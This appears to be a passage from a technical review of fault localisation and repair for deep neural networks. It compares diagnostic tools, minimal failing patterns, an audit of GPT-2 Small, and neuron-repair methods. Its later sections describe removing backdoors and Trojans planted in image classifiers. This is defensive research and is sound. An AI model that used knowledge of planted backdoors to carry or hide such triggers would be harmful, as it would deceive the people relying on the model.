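Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, tested DeepFD, DeepDiagnosis, Neuralint and UMLAUT on the same 22 faulty programs. Neuralint applies 23 rules to the program without training the network. UMLAUT combines such rules with checks during training. Thirteen of the faulty programs were made by using a mutation tool to inject a single fault into a working program that classified digits, small photographs or news articles. The other nine had real faults from Stack Overflow. The team started with 58 real faults but could reliably reproduce only nine.

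Kim and colleagues later added GPT-4, a language model from 2023, which suggested likely faults in each program without training it. In the table, recall is the share of the known faults that a tool named, and precision is the share of its suggestions that were correct. In the last two columns, other fixes that worked also count.

| Tool | Training runs | Recall, known fix | Precision, known fix | Recall, any fix found | Precision, any fix found |
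|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 20 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Neuralint | None | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| UMLAUT | 1 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 1 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 | None | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

The abstract of the 2024 study gives DeepFD's final precision as 0.41, but its results for the individual faults average 0.37.

DeepFD's lead over the other three tools is less impressive than it looks. The real faults came from the collection that its developers had used to evaluate it. On the injected faults, it named an average of more than three of its five kinds of fault per program. Nine of the injected faults were of a kind it could name, and it found four of them. A tool that picked the same number of kinds at random would have found about five.

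The scores for UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis are generous because Humbatova and colleagues left out the tools' misleading suggestions about the last layer's activation function. UMLAUT recommended softmax there in 20 of the 22 programs, although most of them already used it. DeepDiagnosis did the same in 15.

GPT-4 found every injected fault and, on average, 62% of the real ones. It gave four to ten answers per program, so an engineer would still have to test several. The real faults come from public posts, which may have been in GPT-4's training data along with the solutions. This could have inflated its recall on the real faults, although recall was even higher on the injected ones.

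### When several fixes work

A low score against the known fix does not prove that a tool's suggestion was useless, because a different change might have worked just as well. Humbatova and colleagues searched for such alternatives with a *neutrality analysis*:

1. Start with the faulty program and create versions that each differ from it in one setting, such as double the number of epochs or a tenth of the learning rate.
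2. Train each version ten times and average its performance.
3. If a version performs at least as well as the known fix, record it as an alternative fix.
4. Among the versions that perform at least as well as the program they came from, choose the best five and repeat the process with each.

Given 48 hours per program, the search found alternative fixes for 18 of the 22 faults, with an average of 69 per injected fault and 28 per real one. The digit program from the DeepLocalize example had 13 alternatives, which differed from the known fix in an average of 9.5 of 12 settings. The known fix for this program differs between the two studies. Wardat and colleagues corrected the loss function and the activation functions, while the benchmark also lists the learning rate as wrong.

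These results make it hard to speak of a single fault location. Suppose a network learns too little because its learning rate is a tenth of what it should be. Raising the rate may fix this, but so may training for ten times as long. If a fault is the part whose correction removes the failure, the learning rate and the number of epochs both qualify. Each is a repair set by itself if the units are the training program's settings. It therefore makes more sense to judge a tool by applying its suggestion and retraining than by comparing the suggestion with one programmer's fix.

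Two networks can both get 95% of the test images right but fail on different ones, so equal accuracy is a weak standard for someone investigating a particular failure. An alternative fix may leave the original failure in place, so the engineer should rerun the failing input after retraining.

Accepting more fixes also makes a chance match more likely, because the study compared each tool's output with the most similar accepted fix. This may partly explain why recall rose from 0.31 to 0.61 for DeepFD, which made the most suggestions of the four original tools. DeepFD still ranked first, but its lead over Neuralint was not statistically significant.

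### Programs a classifier has not seen

Learned classifiers do much worse on unfamiliar programs. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, collected 5,542 training runs of 38 programs with injected faults. She tested DeepFD's method and that of DEFault, a classifier she and others had introduced in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Each had to distinguish four kinds of fault. Accuracy was above 0.65 for both methods when the training data included other runs of the same program. It fell to 0.32 when the tested programs were entirely new, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

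Further experiments with a simpler classifier suggest that such methods partly identify the program rather than the fault. The classifier correctly identified which of the 38 programs a run came from in 62% of cases, using data from the first five epochs. Jahan also shuffled the fault labels among the runs of each program, so that the labels were unrelated to the faults. On a version of the task with six kinds of fault, the classifier still scored 0.41, compared with 0.47 for the true labels and 0.17 for guessing.

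Fixed rules do not have this weakness, but they were no better at distinguishing the faults. DeepDiagnosis's rules reported a symptom in every run. The rules of AutoTrainer, which also attempts repairs, reported one in 94% of runs. Both tools responded the same way to all kinds of fault. Jahan's results cover only injected faults, so the figures may differ for mistakes that programmers make.

### A classifier that relies on the background

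Suppose a network is trained to tell sheep from goats using photographs in which nearly all the sheep stand on grass and the goats stand on rocks. It labels a photograph of a goat in a meadow "sheep". An engineer divides the photograph into patches and runs ddmin, testing whether the network still answers "sheep". The search removes the whole animal and returns three patches of grass.

Tracing the training of this network would probably reveal nothing abnormal. The loss falls, the accuracy rises, and the weights keep changing without becoming infinite. Accuracy is also high on held-out photographs from the same collection. DeepLocalize would report that the model is correct, and Wardat and colleagues state that they did not target skewed training data. The 2024 benchmark does not test for this either, because its creators excluded faults injected into the training data.

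UMLAUT might issue a warning, because it does so if accuracy on the held-back photographs exceeds 95% after the third epoch. But the engineer would not learn from the warning that grass is involved. With the minimal pattern, the engineer knows to count how many goats in the training data stand on grass and how many sheep do not.

### A learning rate that is too high

Now suppose the photographs are fine but the learning rate is far too high. A simple case shows what happens. Let the loss depend on a single weight *w* as ½*cw*², where *c* is the *curvature*, a measure of how sharply the loss bends. With a learning rate of η, each step multiplies the weight by

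1 − η*c*

If *c* is 30 and η is 0.001, this factor is 0.97, and the weight slowly approaches its best value, zero. If η is 0.1, the factor is −2, so the weight changes sign and doubles in size with every step. After 13 steps, it is more than 8,000 times its original size.

The resulting network may label every photograph "goat". If the engineer takes a sheep photograph that the network mislabels and removes every patch, the label is still "goat". The search cannot begin, because ddmin needs an empty case that passes. The engineer learns that the failure does not depend on what is in the photograph, but not why.

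A trace shows the problem almost immediately. Jahan found that in 211 of the 219 runs in which the loss exploded, it exploded in the first epoch. After one epoch, adding curvature measurements raised the score for detecting such runs in new programs from 0.918 to 0.977, although the margins of error overlap. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A tool can detect the explosion without identifying the setting that caused it. In one program from Stack Overflow, the programmer had set the learning rate to 0.1 instead of 0.001. DeepLocalize stopped the training within a few seconds but reported an error in the output of layer 2. An engineer who relied on this report would have changed a layer that was not at fault. Lowering the learning rate and training again would test the more likely explanation.

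### What each approach needs and when to use it

| | Shrinking a failing case | Tracing the training | Checking the training program with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model's answers, plus its activations for an internal search | Training code and data | Training code |
| Failing input | One | None | None |
| New training runs | None | 1 to 20 with the tools above | None |
| Result | Words, patches or internal units | A layer or setting | A layer or setting |

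If the training code is available, it makes sense to run a rule-based checker first, since one such checker, Neuralint, took an average of nine seconds per program. Asking a language model to review the code is also quick. Either method can produce wrong suggestions, so the engineer should retrain with a suggested change before accepting it.

Tracing should come next if the network does badly on most inputs or if its loss behaves erratically. In the benchmark, which used small networks, DeepDiagnosis took about six seconds per program and UMLAUT took 44. DeepFD took four and a half minutes because it trains each network 20 times. For a model that takes weeks to train, even one more run may be impractical, and the original logs may not contain the layer-by-layer values that a tool such as DeepLocalize checks. The engineer can still trace the first few batches, which is often enough to catch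 an exploding loss.

An engineer should try shrinking first if the network works well overall but fails on particular inputs, or if the training code or data is unavailable. If the search returns a recognisable cue, such as grass, the engineer should examine the training data next. If the network still fails when the entire input has been removed, the engineer should rule out an unsuitable replacement value and then examine the training program.

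## Checking whether a minimal pattern explains the failure

A minimal failing pattern still produces the network's wrong answer after the search has removed everything else, but this doesn't establish why the network failed on the full input. In the goat example, the search returned three patches of grass. The classifier may answer "sheep" whenever a picture contains enough grass, or it may give that answer for most nearly blank pictures. The engineer should find out which is true before adding goats in meadows to the training data, because that will help only if grass is the cause.

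### Five checks

1. *Put the pattern into new contexts.* The engineer pastes the three patches into photographs of goats on rocks that the classifier labels correctly. If the answer changes to "sheep", the grass can trigger the failure in other pictures too. If it stays "goat", the patches may have worked only because the rest of the picture was blank.
2. *Change the pattern alone.* The engineer replaces the three patches with gravel in the original photograph. If the answer becomes "goat", the patches are a repair set. If not, the photograph may contain another sufficient set, such as the remaining grass. Zhou and colleagues ran this check on refused prompts when they reworded only the located words.
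3. *Predict failures on new inputs.* The engineer collects goat photographs that played no part in the search. If the classifier mislabels 30 of 40 goats on grass and 6 of 200 on rocks, grass goes with a failure rate of 75% instead of 3%. The photographs should show different meadows, because 40 pictures of one meadow are hardly better than a single one.
4. *Search again in a different order.* A second search may return other patches of grass, which supports the same explanation. If it returns the goat's white coat, the photograph contains at least two sufficient sets.
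5. *Try random sets of the same size.* The engineer keeps three random patches and repeats this 100 times. If the classifier answers "sheep" in 40 of these tests, there is little reason to blame the grass. If it never does, the true share is probably below 3%, since a share of 3% would produce no such answer in only 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, of such experiments.

Changing the pattern takes one test, and random sets need no new data, so these two checks take the least work. Predicting new failures takes the most work because someone has to collect and label the inputs, but only this check measures how much of the network's overall error the pattern accounts for.

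### Questions cut down to a word

Experiments from 2018 to 2020 showed why such checks are necessary. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted words from questions one by one. They chose words whose removal hardly lowered the network's confidence, and stopped when any further deletion would change the answer. Given a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla, one network correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. It gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was reduced to the word "did".

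Feng and colleagues used three tasks: answering a question about a paragraph, answering a question about a picture, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Reduction left an average of 2.3 words in the questions for the first two tasks and 1.5 words in the sentences for the third. For each task, the researchers gave crowd workers either the full or the reduced version of 200 examples that the network had answered correctly. The workers also chose between each reduced version and one cut to the same length by deleting words at random. All figures are percentages except the accuracy for the paragraph task, which is a score for overlap with the correct answer.

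| Task | People's accuracy, full input | People's accuracy, reduced input | Preferred the reduced version to the random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7 |
| Sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3 |
| Sentence does neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| Sentence contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9 |
| Question about a picture | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6 |

The networks gave the same answers to the full and shortened questions, because the search accepted only deletions that preserved those answers. The remaining words looked almost random to people. This comparison differs from the check with random sets, which would give the randomly shortened questions to the network.

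It helps to save the intermediate versions of an input and read them in order, because the final fragment alone doesn't show where the meaning disappeared. In one example, the question was where the Broncos, an American football team, had practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph gave one place for them and another for their opponents. The search deleted "Broncos" first. From then on, no reader could have known which team the question was about, but the network kept giving the Broncos' location with about the same confidence.

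In all three tasks, the search left the paragraph, the picture or the other sentence whole. The network may be able to guess the answer from that alone. The Tesla paragraph, for example, mentions few things that money could have paid for. Before blaming the word "did", an engineer should give the network the paragraph without a question.

### Images with 5% of their pixels

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) searched for *sufficient input subsets*. Their program repeatedly masks the unit whose removal leaves the network most confident in its original answer, until every unit is masked. It then restores the units in reverse order until that confidence reaches a chosen threshold.

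The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single unit takes the confidence below the threshold. Without the last unit the program restored, the confidence was below the threshold. The program had chosen to remove that unit because removing any other would have left the confidence equally low or lower. This guarantee requires about p²/2 tests for p units, or roughly half a million for an image of 1,024 pixels.

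The program then masks the whole set and searches the rest of the input for another, repeating this until the network no longer gives the same answer from what remains. In one beer review, it found three sets of words with no word in common, each enough for the network to predict a high aroma rating, so an engineer who stopped after one search would have missed two of them.

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied this method to image classifiers. They kept 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 photograph, about 51 of 1,024, and masked the rest. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly. For the last two columns, they trained new networks on images that contained only those pixels.

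| Network | Whole images | 5% chosen by the search | 5% at random | New network, chosen pixels | New network, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The chosen pixels clearly pass the check with random sets, since the original networks did no better than guessing among ten classes when given random pixels instead. On average, the networks were slightly more confident about the chosen pixels than about the whole image. Four people who looked at the chosen pixels of 100 images recognised 19.2% of the images, compared with about 94% for whole CIFAR-10 images in an earlier test.

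The sets were smaller for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, even though the network was less confident about the misclassified images. An unusually small pattern may therefore be a sign that an image classifier has made a mistake. Rabin and colleagues found almost no such difference in networks that process code.

The search order considerably affected which pixels were chosen. For ResNet20, the chosen pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the images, which Carter and colleagues traced to how their program broke ties between equally dispensable pixels. A faster version of the search, which masks many pixels at once, found sets concentrated at the edges of CIFAR-10 images, unlike the original search.

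They used the faster version on ImageNet's larger photographs, and the pixels again lay mostly near the borders. They conclude that the network, Inception v3, relies heavily on backgrounds. The sets show that border pixels can be enough for a confident answer. But the search also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, so it may be partly responsible for the concentration at the borders.

### Do networks use these cues on ordinary inputs?

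These results may mean that the network uses the same few words or pixels when it sees the whole input, in which case the pattern points to a real weakness. They may instead mean that the removals created an input so unlike the training data that a confident answer reveals little about the network's normal behaviour.

Carter and colleagues argue that the chosen pixels contain real cues in the data. Their main evidence is that new networks learned to classify images from those pixels alone, even when the search had used a different type of network. Some of the ImageNet sets also show recognisable background. The set for a giant panda included bamboo, and the set for a pizza followed the plate and the table.

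The way the search selects pixels could also explain the retraining result. Suppose the search tends to keep dark pixels when the original network answers "ship" and bright ones when it answers "truck". A new network can then learn the original network's answer from the selection, even if dark pixels are no more common in photographs of ships. The new networks' accuracy would be close to the original network's, as it is in the table. Randomly chosen pixels can't carry this information, so the 50% to 54% accuracy in the last column is better evidence of what a few pixels contain. It is five times the accuracy of guessing but far below 92%.

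Several findings favour the explanation that the inputs were abnormal. A ResNet18 network classified 94.8% of its own 5% images correctly, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of them correctly. Carter and colleagues conclude that the data contain many different cues and that each network learns some of them. Alternatively, the patterns may fit quirks of one network's weights. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024, so a search for choices that keep the confidence high can find one even if the network never depends on those pixels in a full photograph.

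Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because training rewards a network for being certain of the right answer on normal inputs but never teaches it to be uncertain about fragments. They trained their networks further to spread their probability over all possible answers when given a reduced input. Accuracy on full inputs changed by less than one percentage point, and the average length of a reduced question on the paragraph task rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words. Confidence in very short fragments was evidently not necessary for doing well on normal questions, but the networks may still have used the words in those fragments when given full questions.

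The answer probably varies from pattern to pattern. Both studies mostly tested what networks do with reduced inputs, but the disagreement is about full ones. Replacing the bamboo in an otherwise complete panda photograph would be more informative than another masked-image experiment.

### What newer models do

Studies from 2025 and 2026 contain evidence for both readings. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes training the older language model BERT to select a sufficient set of words along with its answer. These sets were larger than those found by two search methods, including Carter and colleagues', but preserved the answer significantly more reliably. This suggests that some of the smaller sets worked only when the other words were masked in a particular way.

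*Prompt Minimization* (2026) notes that large amounts of blank space or masked text also lower the accuracy of more recent language models, although such filler contains almost nothing to distract them. A failure that persists under heavy masking may therefore be partly caused by the masks.

There is also evidence that superficial cues influence models in complete, ordinary text. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that certain expressions in the reasoning that language models write before answering made the models too confident. The models often gave wrong answers with high confidence even after writing that they lacked information. Nobody had deleted any of the text, so an abnormal input cannot explain the overconfidence. But the cues were in the models' own writing, so the study does not show how models respond to cues in a user's prompt.

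The conclusion can depend on how strictly the test defines "the same answer". *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) looks for the fewest reasoning steps that preserve a model's answer, and distinguishes this from also keeping the probabilities of all possible answers nearly unchanged. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a network classified "Two man is dancing on the street" as contradicting another sentence, with a confidence of 0.977. When the sentence was reduced to "dancing", the network gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.706. This reduction passes a test that checks only the answer, but fails one that allows the confidence to change by at most 0.1.

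Shortened prompts for recent models transfer better than Carter and colleagues' pixels did. In Alfageeh and colleagues' runs with more random word choice, prompts shortened for one model gave usable output on another in 28 of 30 pairings, with an average accuracy of 75.1%. Qwen-2.5-72B did better with prompts shortened for three other models (100%) than with its own (90.8%). These prompts evidently kept content that several models could use. But the transfer tests used the same two test cases as the search, so they do not show whether the prompts would work on new cases.

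Zhou and colleagues' fragments for GPT-5 also make more sense to people than the fragment "did", but this may reflect their choice of prompts rather than progress since 2018. A fairer comparison would give current chat models Feng and colleagues' questions, shorten the questions in the same way, and ask people to answer what is left. A chat model can also reply with a clarifying question, which the 2018 networks could not do.

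### An audit of GPT-2 Small

An audit of a small language model shows how far these checks can change an explanation. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million weights, 300 unfinished sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct continuation is "Mary". A program generated the sentences from lists of names, places and eight objects. The model completed 239 correctly and failed on 61.

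For each sentence, the researchers recorded the activity of 24,576 sparse features from layer 8 of the twelve-layer model. As in spectrum-based fault localisation, they looked for features that were more active in failures. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found 146 features whose activity differed significantly between failed and successful trials.

The largest difference was in feature 17,491, which was active in 42 of the 61 failed trials and only 3 of the 239 successful ones. Its Tarantula score would be 0.98 and its Ochiai score 0.80, using the formulas for ranking neurons. A public catalogue of features, with descriptions written by language models, linked it to cryptographic keys.

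The feature was active in exactly the 45 trials where one person gave the other "the keys". The researchers first supposed that the word activated the model's representation of encryption keys, and that this disrupted its choice of name. They then tested this explanation in three ways.

- *Removing the feature.* They subtracted its contribution from the activations at every token of the 45 sentences. If it caused the failures, the model should have done better. It got two sentences right instead of three.
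- *Predicting failures without features.* A simple classifier predicted failures from the raw activations of layer 8 with a score of 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the 100 best features, the score was 0.927, and with feature 17,491 alone, it was 0.839. The features were easier to name than the raw activations but predicted the failures no better.
- *Repeating the audit on new sentences.* Across five sets of 300 sentences, including the original set, the model failed on 75% to 93% of those with "the keys". Feature 17,491 came first in only one of the five audits.

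The feature is thus a real counterpart to neuron M in the example with 200 runs, which was on whenever the network failed but had no effect on the output. However, the failed removal does not prove that the feature plays no part. Several features may carry the same information, so removing one changes little, or the word may have caused the failure in an earlier layer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) similarly warns that a connection inside a language model can score highly because it passes a signal on, even if the component it belongs to does not drive the behaviour.

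### What the audit shows about the word "keys"

The evidence about the word itself is much stronger. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). The failure rate was at most 16.2% for each of the other seven objects, including "the flowers", so the plural alone does not explain the failures.

The groups of sentences being compared also differ in their names and places. But if the program chose the objects independently of everything else, the comparison works like an experiment with random assignment, and the difference of about 86 percentage points is a good estimate of the word's average effect in sentences of this kind. The other four sets of sentences, which were not used in the discovery, confirm the effect.

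The comparison cannot show what caused any particular failure. To find that out, an engineer would change "the keys" to "the ball" in a failed sentence, keeping the names and the place the same. If the model then answers correctly, the word is a repair set for that sentence. Repeating this for all 42 failures would also show whether some have a different cause. A few probably do, since 7.5% of the sentences without the word also fail.

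The kind of failure the word causes is also unclear. The scoring marks a continuation as wrong if it does not begin with the correct name. The model may have named the wrong person, or it may have continued with an ordinary phrase such as "the police", which fits keys better than flowers. In the second case, the sentence still makes sense, and the test is partly at fault. Sorting the 42 wrong answers into names and other words would settle this without further runs.

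Finding the mechanism requires intervening inside the model. If changing "the keys" to "the ball" corrects the answer, activation patching between the two sentences could show which features matter together, while removing a single feature cannot.

After excluding the sentences with "the keys", Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found only five features with significant differences. The 19 remaining failures had no similarly clear pattern. They stress that their results cover one small model, one layer and one task.

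### Many failing inputs, few causes

In the audit, a single word accounts for more than two-thirds of the failures. Counting 61 failures as 61 problems would greatly overestimate how much is wrong with the model. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) similarly objects to comparing test methods by how many wrong predictions they find, because many inputs fail for the same reason.

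Yuan, Wang and Su (2024), in *See the Forest, not Trees*, measured how misleading such counts can be. They changed photographs in ways that should not affect the answer, such as altering the brightness or turning an animal's head, and counted the changed images that a network answered differently from the originals. They prepared 1,988 kinds of change for each of eight networks, and every kind could cause errors.

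They then tested each network with between 10 and 1,000 kinds of change, keeping the number of altered images in each test the same. With more kinds of change, the number of failing images fell in six of the nine test methods and showed no clear trend in the other three. A tester who uses ten kinds of change can therefore find as many failing images as one who uses a thousand, but miss the other 990 weaknesses.

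The failing images were also poor training material. When Yuan and colleagues trained the networks further on all the failing images they had found, every network became more fragile under about 30% of the kinds of change. Few of the failing images had come from those kinds, so the other kinds dominated the training.

Their remedy is to count properties instead of images. If changing the brightness causes errors, that counts as one error, however many images it affects. The equivalent for minimal failing patterns is to search for them in many failing inputs and group the results. In 2018, Carter and colleagues grouped the patterns behind confident answers of "4" on handwritten digits and found eight groups. One consisted of parallel slanted lines, which occur in no other digit.

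An engineer can also use such groups to predict how the network will behave on new inputs. For a convolutional network that rated the aroma of beer from reviews, many patterns were general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice". If the network relies on these words in full reviews, it should overrate the aroma of beers that reviewers praise only for their taste. An engineer can test this by collecting such reviews and checking the network's ratings.

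The number of groups can still differ from the number of faults. Errors from changes in brightness and errors from changes in contrast may both come from training photographs with too little variety in lighting. Two different faults, such as skewed training data and stopping training too early, can also produce the same pattern.

### When the true cause is known

All the checks so far test an explanation indirectly. A direct test needs a network with a deliberately planted fault, so that the right answer is known in advance. Carter and colleagues came close with networks that predict whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. Biologists already know many of the short DNA sequences that such proteins attach to. Across 422 data sets, the sufficient sets resembled these known sequences more closely than did the results of the other methods they tried.

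This result supports the search method only if the networks had learned the biology. Carter and colleagues argue that such accurate networks must have learned it. But an accurate network can also rely on a shortcut, and a correct explanation of its prediction would then differ from the known sequence. The test also concerned correct predictions, so it provides little evidence about failures.

They also prove that their method recovers the structure of some simple functions. Suppose a spam filter has one detector for "urgent" and "invoice" together and another for "prize", and uses the higher of the two scores. If both detectors respond strongly enough, the method returns two sets, the pair and the single word. If the filter uses the lower score instead, both detectors have to respond, and the method returns one set with all three words. A single pattern can therefore combine the triggers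 of two detectors without showing which words belong to which detector.

The Trojan in Sun and colleagues' face-recognition network is the closest to a real fault among the planted causes described earlier. They located the square that triggered it, which is good evidence that such methods find a strong, compact trigger. Faults from ordinary training may be harder to find, because no attacker has tied them to one small part of the input.

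An engineer could test this with the mail filter in four steps:

1. Add honest messages that contain both "Thursday" and "refund" to the training data, with the wrong label "spam", and train the filter. Train a second filter without them.
2. Select new honest messages that only the first filter marks as spam.
3. Run the search on each message and compare the result with the two planted words.
4. Do the same with random sets of equal size.

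If the search returns "Thursday", "refund" and "team", it has found both planted words, but one of the three words it returned is wrong. The second filter identifies which failures come from the planted messages. Feng et al. and Carter et al. studied networks with no planted fault, so their results cannot show how often a minimal pattern contains the true cause.

### Do minimal patterns help people find faults?

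In the human tests in these studies, Feng and colleagues' crowd workers answered shortened questions, the four people in the CIFAR-10 experiment sorted masked pictures, and Yuan and colleagues' 18 doctoral students judged whether two changes to an image were of the same kind. No one had to find a fault, so these tests provide no evidence that minimal patterns make debugging faster.

The results give some reason for doubt. A programmer who sees `<SELECT>` knows which part of the browser to examine, but can't tell what to try next from a fragment such as "did" or 51 scattered pixels. When a fragment does make sense, people may accept the first explanation that fits it. The label "cryptographic keys" led Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi to such an explanation, which they gave up only after testing it.

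A useful study would divide engineers into three groups and give them networks with planted faults. One group would receive only the failing inputs, another would also receive the minimal patterns, and the third would receive random fragments of the same length in place of the patterns. The study should measure both how long the engineers take and how often they settle on the wrong cause, since a persuasive pattern could make them faster but less accurate.

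## Using a minimal pattern to repair the model

Repairing the network is a stricter test of where the fault lies than drawing a heat map. A heat map of the goat photograph may look convincing even if the grass did not cause the error. If certain neurons carry the fault, changing them should make the network label new photographs of goats in meadows correctly without changing its other answers.

The mail filter with neurons A, B and C shows why the second condition matters. If an engineer holds A at 0.1, its value in the passing message, the honest invoice message scores 0.9 instead of 1.7 and gets through. But A may also help the filter recognise real spam. A fraudulent message with activations of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 then scores 0.8 instead of 1.5, so it reaches the inbox too.

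A repair that works doesn't prove that the engineer found the fault. Raising the filter's threshold from 1 to 1.8 also lets the invoice message through, although nothing was wrong with the threshold in particular. It would also let through any spam that scores between those values. The engineer therefore has to make the same kind of change elsewhere and check whether it works equally well.

### IDNN: freezing neurons

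IDNN, a 2024 method, looks for a small group of neurons to *freeze*, which means holding each neuron's output constant across all inputs. It doesn't change any weights. The frozen neurons are a repair set for a whole class of failures rather than a single case.

IDNN chooses which neurons to freeze by measuring how much each one contributes to the unwanted behaviour. Its developers applied it to unfair decisions, *weak classes* (those the network recognises much less reliably than the others), and *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviours like the Trojan in the face-recognition network. They report that it did better than earlier methods while freezing very few neurons.

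Two rival teams have since tested it, though not on weak classes. In *AtPatch*, Weng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran it on transformers with three kinds of backdoor attack. The table shows percentages averaged over the three attacks. Attack success is how often the network assigns an image containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

| Images | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
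|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 99.8 | 10.8 | 98.4 | 91.6 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 98.4 | 1.2 | 86.3 | 81.1 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 98.3 | 16.5 | 82.1 | 46.8 |

IDNN removed most of each backdoor, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered the network's accuracy by more than 35 points. Weng and colleagues attribute this drop to the attention step. They say it makes a neuron behave differently from one input to the next, so no fixed change suits all inputs. They were comparing IDNN with their own method, which did much better.

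IDNN did less damage when it was used to reduce unfairness, measured as the share of people whose prediction changes when only a protected attribute, such as race or age, changes. Over seven combinations of data set and attribute, IDNN lowered this share from 9.9% to 2.7% on average, while accuracy fell from 79.2% to 77.7%. It completely removed the effect of race on predictions of reoffending, but age still changed the income prediction for 9.8% of people, down from 19.0%.

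### Minimal or only small?

IDNN's developers set out to find a minimal set of neurons, but they claim only to have found a very small one. Measuring neurons one at a time cannot show that a set is minimal, because two neurons may carry the same signal and both score highly even though freezing one would be enough.

The set can also be large. In some of Weng and colleagues' settings, IDNN froze 80% of the neurons, and the backdoor in the CIFAR-10 network still worked on many images.

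An engineer can check whether a repair is minimal by unfreezing each neuron in turn. Each test needs a threshold for success because it covers many inputs. For example, the repair might count as successful if the attack works on at most 5% of images with the trigger. If unfreezing a neuron keeps the rate at or below 5%, the engineer can leave it unfrozen. Repeating this until unfreezing any one remaining neuron would push the rate above 5% gives a 1-minimal repair set. Each neuron removed from the set is one less source of side effects. For 20 frozen neurons, this takes at most 210 tests, each on many images.

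### INNER, FairFLRep and SHARPEN

Other methods change the weights of the neurons they find instead of fixing their outputs. INNER, from *Interpretability Based Neural Network Repair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), estimates how much each neuron contributes to the unwanted behaviour using *probes*, which are simple models that read information from a network's activations. It then optimises the weights of the neurons it selects.

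*FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) deals only with unfairness between groups, such as different error rates for men and women. The method takes examples not used in training and divides them into those the network gets right and those it gets wrong. It scores each weight by its effect on the output and by its gradient, which indicates how much a small change to the weight would change the loss. It then adjusts the weights that these scores mark as suspicious to reduce the difference between the groups. On four face-image datasets and four tabular ones, Openja and colleagues report larger gains in fairness than with Arachne, an earlier repair method that ignores group differences, and say that the repairs preserved accuracy.

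Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, describe SHARPEN, which works in four steps:

1. Estimate how much each unit in a layer adds to the output, using an approximation of *Shapley values*. A Shapley value averages a unit's effect over all combinations of the other units.
2. Compare these contributions between a faulty and a normal state, and select the layers where they differ most.
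3. Within those layers, select the neurons or filters with the largest differences.
4. Search for better weights by trying batches of random adjustments. Each new batch concentrates on the region where the previous one did best. The search penalises remaining failures, lost accuracy, abnormal activations and large changes to the weights.

In one test, selecting 20 neurons gave a better result than selecting fewer or more. That makes 20 a good setting for the search, but it does not show that all 20 neurons are needed.

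For backdoors, the normal state in the second step comes from the same network before the attack. Anyone who has that network can use it in place of the faulty one, but an engineer who downloaded a network with a backdoor already in it has no clean version to compare it with. The backdoor results therefore show how well the repair works under unusually good conditions for localisation.

The next table compares INNER and SHARPEN using Sun and colleagues' figures. All values are percentage changes from the network before repair, and the backdoor rows are averages over three attacks. *Adversarial* images contain tiny changes that an attacker calculated to mislead the network.

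| Failure and network | INNER, failures | INNER, accuracy | SHARPEN, failures | SHARPEN, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, VGG13 | −90.4 | −8.0 | −98.7 | −1.0 |
| Backdoor, ResNet18 | −89.3 | +4.7 | −100.0 | +4.7 |
| Backdoor, VGG16 | −80.5 | −5.1 | −91.9 | −5.3 |
| Adversarial, VGG13 | −72.2 | −0.1 | −95.0 | −0.7 |
| Adversarial, ResNet18 | −99.5 | −10.2 | −99.8 | −0.4 |

INNER's gain in accuracy on ResNet18 cannot be right, because it includes a 19.86% increase on one attack from a reported starting accuracy of 86.89%, which would put the network above 100%. SHARPEN's accuracy losses are small in most settings but reached 11.3% for one backdoor on VGG16.

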